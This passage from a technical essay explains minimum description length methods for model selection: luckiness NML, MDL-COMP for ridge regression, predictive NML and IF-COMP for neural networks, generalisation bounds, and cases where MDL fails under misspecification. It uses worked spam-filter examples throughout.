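Grünwald and Roos prefer to give each setting θ a weight v(θ), the luckiness function from the earlier discussion of penalties. The code length for labels y becomes

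min over θ of [−log₂ p(y | θ) − log₂ v(θ)] + log₂ C

where C is the sum, or integral, of the largest value of p(y′ | θ) · v(θ) over all possible data y′. Maximum likelihood turns into penalised likelihood, and C can be finite even if the model fits everything.

The regression with one e-mail is an example, with one feature equal to 1, σ = 1, and the weight v(θ) = exp(−λθ²/2), which corresponds to weight decay of strength λ. The best θ is then y/(1+λ) instead of y, and the complexity log₂ C is ½ log₂(1 + 1/λ). That is 0.5 bits for λ = 1 and 3.33 bits for λ = 0.01, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The code is short for responses near zero and long for responses far from zero.

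Weight decay does not help for the class with a separate probability for each e-mail. Each e-mail has its own weight w, and a penalty that is the same for w and −w treats "spam" and "not spam" alike, so each label still takes one bit. The luckiness function has to connect the e-mails, for example by giving weight 1 to every setting in which e-mails that contain a link share one probability and the rest share another, and weight 2^(−17) to all other settings. Memorising the labels then adds a penalty of 17 bits.

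For the observed labels, the setting (0.2, 0.8) takes 14.44 bits, so penalised likelihood selects it over memorising. The complexity adds 4.73 bits, bringing the whole message to 19.16, which is less than the raw 20 even though the class can still fit any labels. If half of each group had been spam, penalised likelihood would have selected memorising, and the message would have taken 21.73 bits. The function v is called a luckiness function because the code is short if the data are of the kind that v favours, and slightly longer than necessary if they aren't.

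According to Grünwald and Roos, a large weight on a setting can express the hope that it will predict well even on a small sample. It doesn't have to mean that the setting is probably true, as it would in a Bayesian prior. They suggest two defaults for when nobody has a preference, but neither helps here.

- If the complexity is finite with equal weights, use equal weights. For the memorising class this gives the 20-bit code again.
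- If it is infinite, set aside the first few cases and use their likelihood as v. With at least as many features as cases, the model still fits all the responses exactly, so the integral is still infinite.

A class that can fit any labels therefore needs a preference for some settings over others, and the application sometimes supplies one. For example, *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) uses luckiness NML to work out which variables cause which others, with a penalty that favours graphs with few arrows.

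### Ridge regression with more features than cases

Dwivedi and colleagues used luckiness functions to build MDL-COMP, a complexity measure for linear regression. Its codes come from ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Each direction in feature space gets its own penalty λᵢ, and the receiver can work out the directions from the inputs.

MDL-COMP assumes that the data come from a linear model with true coefficients and Gaussian noise. It takes the ridge code with the smallest expected excess over the code based on the true distribution, which uses λᵢ = σ²/wᵢ². Here wᵢ is the component of the true coefficients along direction i. The excess, in bits per case, is

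(1/2n) Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢwᵢ²/σ²)

where ρᵢ is the square of the i-th singular value of X and measures how much the inputs vary along that direction. The ratio ρᵢwᵢ²/σ² compares signal with noise. A direction with no signal adds nothing, and one with a ratio of 15 adds 2 bits to the whole message. The sum has as many terms as there are cases or features, whichever is smaller.

The receiver also needs the penalties, for which MDL-COMP charges ½ log₂ λᵢ each. This changes the formula to

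(1/2n) Σ log₂(ρᵢ + σ²/wᵢ²).

The table below applies the approximations in the paper's proof sketch to an example with 200 cases, random features with variance 1, noise with variance 1, and coefficients whose squares sum to 1 and are spread evenly over the directions. For comparison, the last column shows the BIC penalty of ½ log₂ n per parameter.

| Features d | Excess, bits per case | MDL-COMP, bits per case | BIC charge, bits per case |
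|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 5.98 | 38 |
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 7.64 | 382 |

Below 200 features, MDL-COMP grows roughly in proportion to d/n. Above 200, it grows like log d, so ten times as many features add only 1.7 bits per case. The excess does not grow there, because the same signal is spread over more directions, so all the growth comes from the bits used to encode the penalties.

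That charge is rough, because it becomes negative when λᵢ is below 1 and leaves out the bits needed to state the penalties to a given precision. Dwivedi and colleagues estimate these bits at about log n per case when d is larger than n. For 200 cases, that is 7.6 bits per case, as much as the largest MDL-COMP value in the table. It is therefore safer to treat MDL-COMP as a measure of complexity than as the length of a message someone could send.

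Dwivedi and colleagues prove that the excess bounds the error of the best ridge fit at the training inputs, and that the same penalties minimise both. They also use ridge regression to explain double descent, in which the test error of plain least squares peaks when d is near n and then falls. In their simulations, ridge regression with a tuned penalty had no such peak. Plotting the test error against MDL-COMP instead of the number of features did not remove the peak, because MDL-COMP also rises with d. They therefore suspect that the peak comes from fitting without a penalty. Least squares with Gaussian noise is maximum likelihood, so this is further evidence against using maximum likelihood on its own when the class can fit any labels.

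### A comparison with cross-validation

MDL-COMP depends on the true coefficients, which nobody knows. A practical version uses one penalty λ for all directions and chooses the value that minimises

|y − Xθ̂|²/2σ² + λ|θ̂|²/2σ² + ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢ/λ)

where θ̂ is the ridge fit for that λ. This is the luckiness NML length, apart from a constant. The usual alternative, cross-validation, repeatedly fits the model to part of the training data and measures its error on the rest. The practical MDL-COMP needs only one fit for each value of λ.

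The paper compares MDL-COMP and cross-validation on 28 real datasets, with as many training cases as features. MDL-COMP had the lower test error on 17 of the 20 datasets where both methods produced a result. Some differences were large, such as 0.73 against 3.41 on a set of cloud data and 1.06 against 3.00 on house prices. On the other eight datasets, cross-validation failed numerically at low values of λ.

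The setting favours MDL-COMP, though. Most of these datasets have fewer than 20 features, so the models had fewer than 20 training cases. With more training cases, cross-validation did about as well or better. Many of the errors under MDL-COMP are also close to 1. If the responses were standardised, as seems likely from the values, always predicting the average would do about as well.

Cross-validation and MDL-COMP did about equally well on brain scans of people watching films, with 7,200 training cases and 1,280 features. Cross-validation was slightly better for most of the 50 measured points in the brain, and MDL-COMP was much better for many of the rest. Dwivedi and colleagues left deep networks and classification for future work.

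### Refitting with every possible label

Instead of scoring the class on all the training labels, we can ask how uncertain it leaves us about one new case. Predictive NML (pNML) does this for a new input by taking each possible label in turn:

1. Add the new input with that label to the training data.
2. Fit the model to the enlarged data.
3. Record the probability that the fitted model gives to the added label.

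Finally, pNML divides these probabilities by their sum. For a new e-mail with a link, the class that uses the links gives 9/11 for spam and 3/11 for not spam, so pNML predicts spam with probability 3/4. The logarithm of the sum, 0.13 bits here, is the complexity of the new case. The memorising class can give either label probability 1, so the sum is 2, the complexity is 1 bit, and pNML predicts each label with probability 1/2.

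The thesis *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) applies pNML to linear regression with more features than cases. It also develops a version with a luckiness function and uses pNML to detect unfamiliar inputs to neural networks.

Ng and colleagues tested exact pNML on ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier. They paired each of 60 test images with each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, then trained the network from scratch 600 times, each time on the full training set plus one of the 600 labeled images. The network learned the added label almost perfectly every time, even when the image was a handwritten digit and the label was "frog". pNML divides the ten resulting probabilities by their sum, and because all ten were near 1, its prediction was useless, with every label getting about 10%.

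Their method, IF-COMP, refits the network to the new label with a penalty for moving its predictions on the training cases, or its weights, away from those of the original network. They found this penalty too strict when the original network is very confident, because the refitted network then can't fit an unlikely label. So they first soften the probabilities by dividing the network's output scores by a temperature.

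Even this restricted refitting would be slow, so IF-COMP approximates it with the influence functions mentioned earlier, calculated from slopes at the original weights. The refitted probability of label y is about

p(y) · (1 + I(y)/n)

where I(y) is large if the added label would pull hard on weights that the training data do not pin down.

For the ten e-mails with a link, with a spam probability of 0.8, I is 0.25 for "spam" and 4 for "not spam". The approximate refitted probabilities are 0.82 and 0.28, compared with the exact 0.818 and 0.273. Dividing by their sum gives a spam prediction of 0.745 instead of the exact 0.75. The average of I, weighted by the two probabilities, is exactly 1, the number of parameters for this group, so the complexity of a new case here is about the number of parameters divided by the number of cases. For a network, the average influence replaces the parameter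 count and can differ between inputs.

Ng and colleagues' statement that MDL reduces to maximum likelihood therefore applies only to choosing the original network's weights. For predictions, they replace that network's probabilities with those of another code.

### How well the approximation works

On ResNet-18, IF-COMP was 12 to 15 times as fast as an earlier pNML approximation by Zhou and Levine, which changes the weights explicitly. On CIFAR-10 images, its complexity had a correlation of 0.93 with the value from restricted refitting. The correlation was much lower for handwritten digits, which look very different from the training images. These correlations only measure how well IF-COMP approximates restricted refitting, which is itself a choice.

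For a well-calibrated network, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Ng and colleagues measured calibration on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blocky pixels, at five levels of severity. At the three highest levels, IF-COMP was better calibrated than all the alternatives, including an ensemble of 30 separately trained networks. At the second level only the ensemble was better, and at the lowest all the methods were about equal. They tuned the strength of the correction on other corrupted images. Noisy images need a stronger correction than clean ones, so no single strength is best for both.

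They also used the complexity to find wrong labels in the training data and to recognise inputs from an unfamiliar source. The table gives the percentage chance that the method ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so random guessing would score 50. The unfamiliar inputs in the last three rows resemble the training images.

| Task | IF-COMP | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|
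| Wrong labels, CIFAR-10, human errors | 96.9 | 95.4 |
| Wrong labels, CIFAR-10, errors that depend on the image | 88.1 | 55.8 |
| Wrong labels, CIFAR-10, 60% random | 97.8 | 64.4 |
| Wrong labels, CIFAR-100, human errors | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Wrong labels, CIFAR-100, 60% random | 95.2 | 58.4 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, MNIST | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 90.6 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, CIFAR-100 | 79.4 | 81.1 |

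The score for finding wrong labels adds the loss on each label to its complexity. Early in training, the network has not yet fitted the wrong labels, so their loss is high. Later it memorises them, and their loss falls but their complexity rises. A search based on the loss alone would then miss them.

On CIFAR-100, no method did better than guessing on human errors, and IF-COMP ranked in the middle for unfamiliar inputs. The best temperature for unfamiliar inputs also varied widely between datasets. The factor that multiplies the output scores was 2 on MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. Ng and colleagues chose this factor with a separate set of unfamiliar examples, which is standard for this benchmark, but someone who deploys a classifier may not know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

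### A simple class that predictive NML cannot learn

The usual argument for pNML is that, once the training data are fixed, it has the smallest worst-case regret on the new label. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, derive this and the corresponding property of NML from a general framework that allows the data to come from a distribution outside the class. At one extreme the data come from the class itself, and at the other they can come from anywhere. Between these extremes, they find that the worst-case regret is about the same as if the data had come from the class, so the size of the class matters more than how complicated the source is. Their worked examples are smooth classes such as coins and Markov chains, not networks.

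But a small worst-case regret on one label doesn't guarantee that a method learns. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (Fogel and Feder, 2025) gives an example where pNML fails. Suppose exactly one sender in the world sends spam, and each hypothesis names one sender. We have received e-mails from 1,000 different senders, none of them spam, and now one arrives from a new sender. Some hypothesis fits all the data perfectly if we label the new e-mail "not spam", and the hypothesis that names this sender fits perfectly if we label it "spam". So pNML predicts spam with probability 1/2, and it would do the same for a new sender after a million clean e-mails. Its regret stays at one bit per prediction. A variant that normalises the probability of all the labels together, instead of only the new one, fails in the same way.

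This class is far simpler than a neural network, and other methods learn it easily. Fogel and Feder propose judging a method by its average regret when it predicts each label from all the others. A method based on a mixture of the hypotheses then has a regret of at most about (D/N) log₂ N bits per label for N cases, where D is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For the spam senders D is 1, so with 1,000 e-mails the regret is at most about 0.01 bits per label. But for a network that can fit any labels on its training cases, D is at least N. The bound is then at least log₂ N bits per label, which is not useful because guessing between two classes already has a regret of at most 1 bit.

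## Checking whether the chosen model can be trusted

MDL picks the candidate that describes the labels we already have in the fewest bits, but we usually want a model that predicts labels we don't have yet. Several theorems connect short descriptions to good predictions, but each has conditions that real data can violate.

### What a short code guarantees

Barron and Cover's theory from 1991 bounds the error of a two-part MDL estimate by the excess length of its code. Takeishi and Takeuchi (2024), in *Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models*, state the result for labels given inputs. The sender picks the hypothesis that minimises

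label bits + α · parameter bits

with a fixed factor α greater than 1. If the labels come from a true distribution p*, then

average error ≤ (1/n) · average of (label bits + α · parameter bits − label bits under p*).

So if the message is on average only a little longer than the ideal one, the chosen hypothesis is on average close to the truth. The theorem measures the error of a hypothesis p by

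d(p) = −α log₂ E[(p(y|x) / p*(y|x))^(1/α)]

where E averages over new cases. This is zero if p equals p*, and it grows as the two move apart.

The formula also shows why α has to exceed 1. With α = 1, the expression in square brackets is just p/p*, and its average over the labels is the sum of p over all labels, which is 1. Then d(p) is zero for every hypothesis, good or bad, and the theorem is true but empty. A larger α gives a more informative measure of error, but the sender has to count the parameter bits α times. (The lengths α · L still satisfy the Kraft inequality, so this is still a code, only a slightly wasteful one.)

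Suppose the true spam probabilities are 0.2 without a link and 0.8 with one, and the sender uses the four-value grid with α = 2. The parameters then count for 8 bits instead of 4, and the nearest hypothesis, (1/8, 7/8), uses 0.032 more bits per e-mail than the true probabilities would. The average error is therefore at most 8/n + 0.032, which is 0.43 for 20 e-mails, 0.072 for 200 and 0.036 for 2,000. By the same measure, the hypothesis that every e-mail has a 50% chance of being spam has an error of 0.15, so the theorem's bound is not useful at 20 e-mails but is fairly useful at 200.

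The bound never falls below 0.032 here because the true distribution isn't on the grid. The theorem still holds, but its bound can't be smaller than the gap between the true distribution and the nearest hypothesis.

The usual difficulty with neural networks is the number of weights. With m weights, the standard two-part code gives a bound of order m log n / n, which is useless if m is larger than n. Takeishi and Takeuchi avoid this for a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m units, and one output. The hidden units are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. The weights into the hidden layer are fixed, so the sender only has to describe the m weights that lead to the output.

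Most directions in the space of these m weights barely affect the output. The d(d+3)/2 most important ones account for about 97% or more of the total Fisher information. With d = 10 inputs, that is 65 directions, even if there are 10,000 hidden units. The code records the position along these directions and sets the other coordinates to zero. The leading term of the bound is then of order d² log n / n, whatever the number of hidden units.

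This is an example of a large model with a short code and a limited guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the inputs and noise are Gaussian and that a network of this form generated the data. The underlying bound for linear regression also has a term for the directions the code leaves out, and that term doesn't shrink with more data if the number of encoded directions is fixed. Since training never changes the first layer, the theorem doesn't cover networks that learn their own features.

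### Bounding the error rate of a classifier

Another bound limits the share of wrong predictions and doesn't need a probability model of the labels. It applies to any countable list of classifiers with a code fixed in advance. If a classifier has a codeword of L bits and makes a fraction ê of errors on n training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

ê + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

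for all classifiers on the list at once.

For any one classifier, the chance that its training error is below its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The bound divides the permitted failure probability δ among the classifiers, and a classifier with an L-bit codeword gets δ · 2^(−L). By the Kraft inequality, these shares add up to at most δ. A classifier with a longer codeword gets a smaller share, so its bound needs a wider margin.

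There are four possible rules for predicting spam from whether an e-mail contains a link: predict spam if it does, predict spam if it doesn't, always predict spam, and never predict spam. Each has a 2-bit codeword. The first rule is wrong for 4 of the 20 e-mails, a training error of 20%. With δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.33, so the true error rate is at most 53%, which doesn't show that the rule is better than random guessing. With 2,000 e-mails and the same training error, the margin is 0.033 and the limit is 23%. For a rule with a 1,000-bit codeword, the limit would be 62% with the same 2,000 e-mails and training error.

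In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) distinguish guarantees that hold on average over training sets, like Barron and Cover's, from guarantees that hold with high probability, like this one. They trace the second kind to Rissanen's MDL principle, by way of Barron, Cover and others. For continuous weights, a KL divergence replaces the codeword length, as in the bits-back argument. Grünwald and Roos report that such bounds have given nontrivial limits for deep networks on some real datasets. The bounds are often too loose to use, as was the limit that Yang and colleagues derived from the prequential regret.

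### A case where more data doesn't help

So far the chosen hypothesis gets better with more data, at least down to the gap between the class and the truth. But in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem in which MDL keeps choosing a poor classifier however much data it gets, although the candidates include a better one. In a numerical version of this problem, each e-mail has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and the data arise as follows.

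1. A fair coin decides whether the e-mail is spam.
2. Feature 0 matches the label with probability 0.8.
3. The e-mail is "hard" with probability 0.6 and otherwise "easy".
4. If it is easy, features 1, 2, 3 and so on all match the label. If it is hard, each of them is a separate coin toss.

Classifier j uses the value of feature j as its prediction. Classifier 0 is wrong 20% of the time. The others are right on easy e-mails and wrong on half of the hard ones, so they are wrong 30% of the time.

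To send 1,000 labels, the sender names a classifier and then states which of its predictions are wrong. Classifier 0 makes about 200 errors, and listing them takes about 717 bits. Any other classifier has a 2^(−600) chance of being right on all 600 hard e-mails by luck, but there are infinitely many classifiers, so one somewhere around number 2^600 will make no errors at all. Naming it takes about 616 bits with Rissanen's code for whole numbers, and it has no errors to list, so this poor classifier gives a shorter message than classifier 0.

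The sender has memorised the hard labels. The lucky classifier's number has about as many binary digits as there are hard e-mails, and it holds the same information as their labels. With 10,000 labels, the totals are about 7,213 and 6,020 bits, so the gap grows. A different classifier is lucky each time, and each is wrong on 30% of new e-mails.

Grünwald and Langford prove that this happens with probability approaching 1 whenever the bad classifier's error rate is less than half of H(μ), where μ is the good classifier's error rate and H(μ) is the number of bits per label needed to encode its errors. The gap between the two error rates can come close to 0.16, for example 36% instead of 20%.

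Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the classifiers, fails on a slightly modified version of the example. The bad classifiers are now wrong on a little more than half of the hard e-mails, so averaging them doesn't cancel their errors. However, the average error rate can't exceed H(μ) in the long run, where μ is the good classifier's error rate. A Bayesian forecaster who predicts the wrong label gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake adds at least one bit to the total code length, which is at most about H(μ) bits per label. If μ is 2%, the limit on the error rate is 14%.

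### Why the failure needs a wrong model class

The code for the errors assumes that a classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every e-mail. This is false in the example, since the bad classifiers are never wrong on easy e-mails. A sender who could use the rule "if features 1, 2, 3 and so on all agree, follow them, and otherwise follow feature 0" would need only about 433 bits. No hypothesis in the class expresses this rule, so the class is misspecified.

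Grünwald and Roos trace the failure to the loss of a property they call no-hypercompression. If the true distribution is in the class, any other hypothesis fixed in advance can beat it by K bits with probability at most 2^(−K). MDL's consistency proofs rely on this. When the truth is outside the class, the best available hypothesis takes its place, and the property may fail. In the example, a given bad classifier beats the good one by about 717 bits on the labels with probability 2^(−600), far above the bound of 2^(−717). With infinitely many bad classifiers, this difference is enough to make MDL choose a bad one.

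The failure also occurs only with a very large class of classifiers. Grünwald and Langford note that Bayesian inference is safe if the class is finite or has a finite VC dimension, and that maximum likelihood is then usually consistent too. They concede that their conversion of yes-or-no classifiers into probabilities is a weak point, since people have mostly used that conversion for classifiers with graded outputs. They suspect, but don't prove, that similar failures exist for neural networks.

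Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) later gave a more ordinary example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They used standard linear regression, which assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere, on data where it wasn't. As the sample grew, the Bayesian posterior moved to models with more and more variables. Grünwald and Roos add that with a finite list of models, the method eventually finds the best one but can still choose very bad ones at fairly large sample sizes. They also cite a 2016 thesis that found the problem in some real datasets.

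### Maximum likelihood and the proposed remedies

Plain maximum likelihood does worse than MDL in the constructed problem. It always chooses a classifier with no errors on the training labels, and the infinite list always contains one. Suppose 80% of the e-mails were hard, so that the bad classifiers were wrong 40% of the time. Specifying a bad classifier that happened to get every training label right would take more than 800 bits, so MDL would choose the good classifier, but maximum likelihood would still choose a bad one.

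The table compares several rules on the original problem. The sample has 1,000 e-mails, of which 600 are hard, and the good classifier makes 200 errors. The lowest score is best.

| Rule | Good classifier | Lucky bad classifier | Error on new e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (label bits only) | 717 | 0 | 30% |
| MDL, Rissanen's whole-number code | 718 | 616 | 30% |
| MDL, code with 2 log₂ j + 1 bits for number j | 718 | 1,201 | 20% |
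| MDL, Rissanen's code, label bits times 0.8 | 575 | 616 | 20% |
| Smallest error bound, with δ = 1/n | 0.26 | 0.47 | 20% |

In the third row, doubling the length of the code for the classifiers prevents the failure. But the longer code also fails if the good classifier is wrong 2% of the time and the bad ones 3%. When the class contains the truth, MDL is consistent under almost any code, but with a misspecified class the choice of code can matter even with unlimited data.

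The last row uses the error bound given above as a selection rule. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule always approaches the best error rate on the list. Grünwald says that similar modifications of MDL by Barron and Yamanishi avoid the defect but no longer have a natural interpretation as codes.

The fourth row applies Grünwald and van Ommen's proposed remedy to a two-part code. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, which multiplies the label bits by η. Multiplying the label bits by 0.8 leads to the same choice as multiplying the parameter bits by 1.25, so 1/η is the factor α from Barron and Cover's theorem. If η is small enough, a version of no-hypercompression holds again.

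No single learning rate η works for every problem, and ordinary MDL or Bayesian methods can't learn η from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen designed a separate procedure, SafeBayes, to do this. It tends to pick a small η when the ordinary posterior stays spread out, and they call its results on their regression data "quite encouraging".

When nothing is wrong with the model, down-weighting delays the use of real patterns in the data. For the original twenty e-mails, the four-value grid saved 4.92 label bits and needed 4 parameter bits, so the class that uses the links had a slightly shorter total code length. With η = 1/2, the saving counts as only 2.46 bits, less than the 4 parameter bits, and the sender would ignore the links until there were about 33 e-mails.

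Statisticians now have several ways to set η, and *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) describes the field as new and fast-moving. Some methods match η to the spread expected across repeated samples, and others calibrate it by resampling the data. A single number can't in general correct the uncertainty of all the parameters at once. Even with down-weighting, the target is still the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence. A few outliers can move that hypothesis a long way, because the code length of a label goes to infinity as its probability goes to zero. Jewson reviews methods that address this problem by replacing the log loss with a less sensitive one.

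### Coin tosses that look like a high-order Markov chain

Universal codes can select the wrong model even when the model class is correct. In *Consistency of the BIC order estimator*, Csiszár and Shields (1999) proved that BIC eventually finds the right order for every stationary, irreducible Markov chain, with no upper limit on the orders considered. But if the data are fair coin tosses, which have order 0, the Bayesian mixture code with Jeffreys' prior selects orders that grow without limit as the sample grows. They state that the same holds for NML.

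On 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the mixture code for order 0 takes about 5 extra bits because it has to learn the probability of heads. With a chain of order 30, almost certainly no block of 30 tosses occurs twice, so every context is new and the mixture code predicts 1/2 each time. This is the true probability, so the code takes exactly 1,000 bits. The chain with a billion parameters therefore has a shorter code than the chain with one, because it learns nothing from the data.

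Stating the order also takes bits. With the code of 2 log₂ j + 1 bits, the simple chain still gives the shorter description at 1,000 tosses. But the bits needed to state a sufficiently high order grow much more slowly than the ½ log₂ n bits needed to learn the probability of heads. By a rough calculation, the high-order chain starts to give the shorter description at about ten million tosses.

BIC avoids the mistake because it adds the full ½ log₂ n for each of the billion parameters, whether or not the data can reach them. The same excess penalty makes BIC a poor approximation to the code length of a large class. According to *Divergence rates of Markov order estimators and their application to statistical estimation* (2013), NML and the mixture code are consistent again if the highest candidate order grows more slowly than log n.

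Fair coins are a special case, because Barron showed that the mixture code finds the right order for almost every setting of the parameters. Csiszár and Shields interpret their own theorem as proof that the "almost" is necessary. Choosing the wrong order also does little harm to prediction, since the high-order chain is chosen only when it has predicted the sequence at least as well as the lower-order one. But it misleads anyone who wants to know whether the past influences the future.

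### Is the choice arbitrary?

Critics of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, often object that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the explanation. Similarly, the choice of grid determined whether the links were worth using for the twenty e-mails.

Grünwald replies that MDL doesn't allow just any code. For a finite list of model classes with finite complexity, NML gives a single answer that doesn't depend on how we write the parameters. He also points to an experiment by Kearns and colleagues in which MDL classified badly. Others later showed that the problem disappeared with a more reasonable code for the hypotheses.

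Grünwald concedes that some freedom remains when the list of model classes is infinite, because someone has to divide the hypotheses into classes. For the inbox where spam came in bursts, we compared chains of order 0 to 3, and order 1 gave the shortest description, at 78.84 bits. But we could have begun the list with another one-parameter class, in which each e-mail is of the same kind as the previous one with some probability θ. It fits these data just as well as order 1, and with one parameter fewer it takes 75.51 bits. MDL doesn't determine which list is right. Grünwald argues that every method that selects models and parameters together has this problem, and that the only alternative is to treat all hypotheses alike, which means maximum likelihood and severe overfitting.

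That seems right, but it is a weaker defence for neural networks, where NML often can't rank the candidates and someone has to choose the code for the weights.

### Does the world have to be simple?

The other objection is that simple hypotheses need not be true. Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, tested this on decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about it. He added branches to trees without changing how they classified the training data, and took the results as strong evidence against the claim that the simpler of two trees that fit the data equally well predicts better. He still expected a preference for simplicity to be useful in many cases. Domingos (1999), in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery*, accepts a preference for simple models when the aim is to understand them, but rejects the claim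 that simplicity always leads to accuracy.

Grünwald defends MDL as a strategy for small samples, without claiming that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Suppose the true curve is eˣ on a limited range, which no polynomial matches exactly. MDL picks a low-degree polynomial when there are few points and higher degrees as points are added, and these can approximate the curve as closely as we like. A second-degree polynomial will be somewhat wrong, but its error on the data fairly indicates its error on new points. A high-degree polynomial fitted to a few points can seem perfect on them and be badly wrong on new ones.

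Rissanen denied that we need a true distribution. He treated a model class as a language for describing regularities, and noise as whatever that language can't compress. He called the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful "meaningless unless some model is 'true'". On this view, consistency is only a sanity check. If a method can't find the true distribution when it is among the candidates, we shouldn't trust it in harder cases.

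The critics still have a good point. If MDL doesn't depend on a true model, it ought to work when every model is wrong, but Grünwald and Langford found it failing in that case. Grünwald calls this "a bit ironic". One could defend the choice in their example on Rissanen's terms, since the message is shorter and the easy e-mails do contain a regularity. But someone who wants to filter spam would still prefer the classifier that is wrong less often.

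*Beyond Occam's Razor* makes a different criticism, that complexity penalties don't account for how the learner found the hypothesis. Someone who tried ten hypotheses is less likely to have found a good fit by luck than someone who tried a million, even if the winning hypotheses are equally complex. A code can allow for this if the search order is fixed beforehand and earlier hypotheses get shorter codewords, but few people write down their search order in advance. The philosopher Sterkenburg has since combined arguments from both sides into a qualified justification of Occam's razor based on statistical learning theory.

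### Signs of trouble in practice

The easiest check is to repeat the comparison with another reasonable code. If the winner changes, it is better to report that the data are insufficient to choose a model. At 20 e-mails, the three grids gave some totals above the raw 20 bits and some below, so there weren't enough data to tell whether links matter. At 200 e-mails in the same proportions, the grids with 11, 4 and 2 values give 151.3, 154.8 and 148.4 bits, all well below the raw 200, so the choice of grid no longer changes the winner. Jewson describes a similar check for Bayesian models, called sensitivity analysis, which involves changing the model slightly and seeing whether the conclusions hold. Formal analyses of this kind are rare.

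A total above the length of the raw labels means that any regularity this code found saved fewer bits than it took to describe. For a small model class, it makes sense to use a simpler class or collect more data. For a neural network, the problem is more likely to be the code, especially if it uses 32 bits for every weight, and a prequential code is a fairer test. If the prequential total is also above the raw length, it helps to check the latest blocks separately, because a large network's poor early predictions can add many bits to the total even if it predicts well by the end.

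The most serious warning sign is that code length and the loss on held-out data, which the sender set aside and never used for fitting or choosing, favour different models. In the constructed spam problem, the chosen classifier makes no errors on its 1,000 training e-mails but about 300 on 1,000 new ones, while the rejected classifier makes about 200 on the same new e-mails. Chance changes each count by only about 15, so the test would reveal the mistake. If the aim is prediction, the choice should then follow the held-out result. Two other useful checks are whether the noise varies from case to case and whether a smaller η changes the choice.

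A chosen model that keeps growing as data arrive is harder to interpret. The model should grow when fitting the curve eˣ, but in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression its growth was the symptom of the failure. We can distinguish these cases by the held-out loss, which should keep falling for eˣ.

Held-out data help only if they resemble the cases the model will later be used on. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues mention blood oxygen levels, which are lower in people who live at high altitude. A diagnostic model from a hospital at sea level could therefore fail in a mountain city, even if its code length and held-out loss at the first hospital were both excellent.
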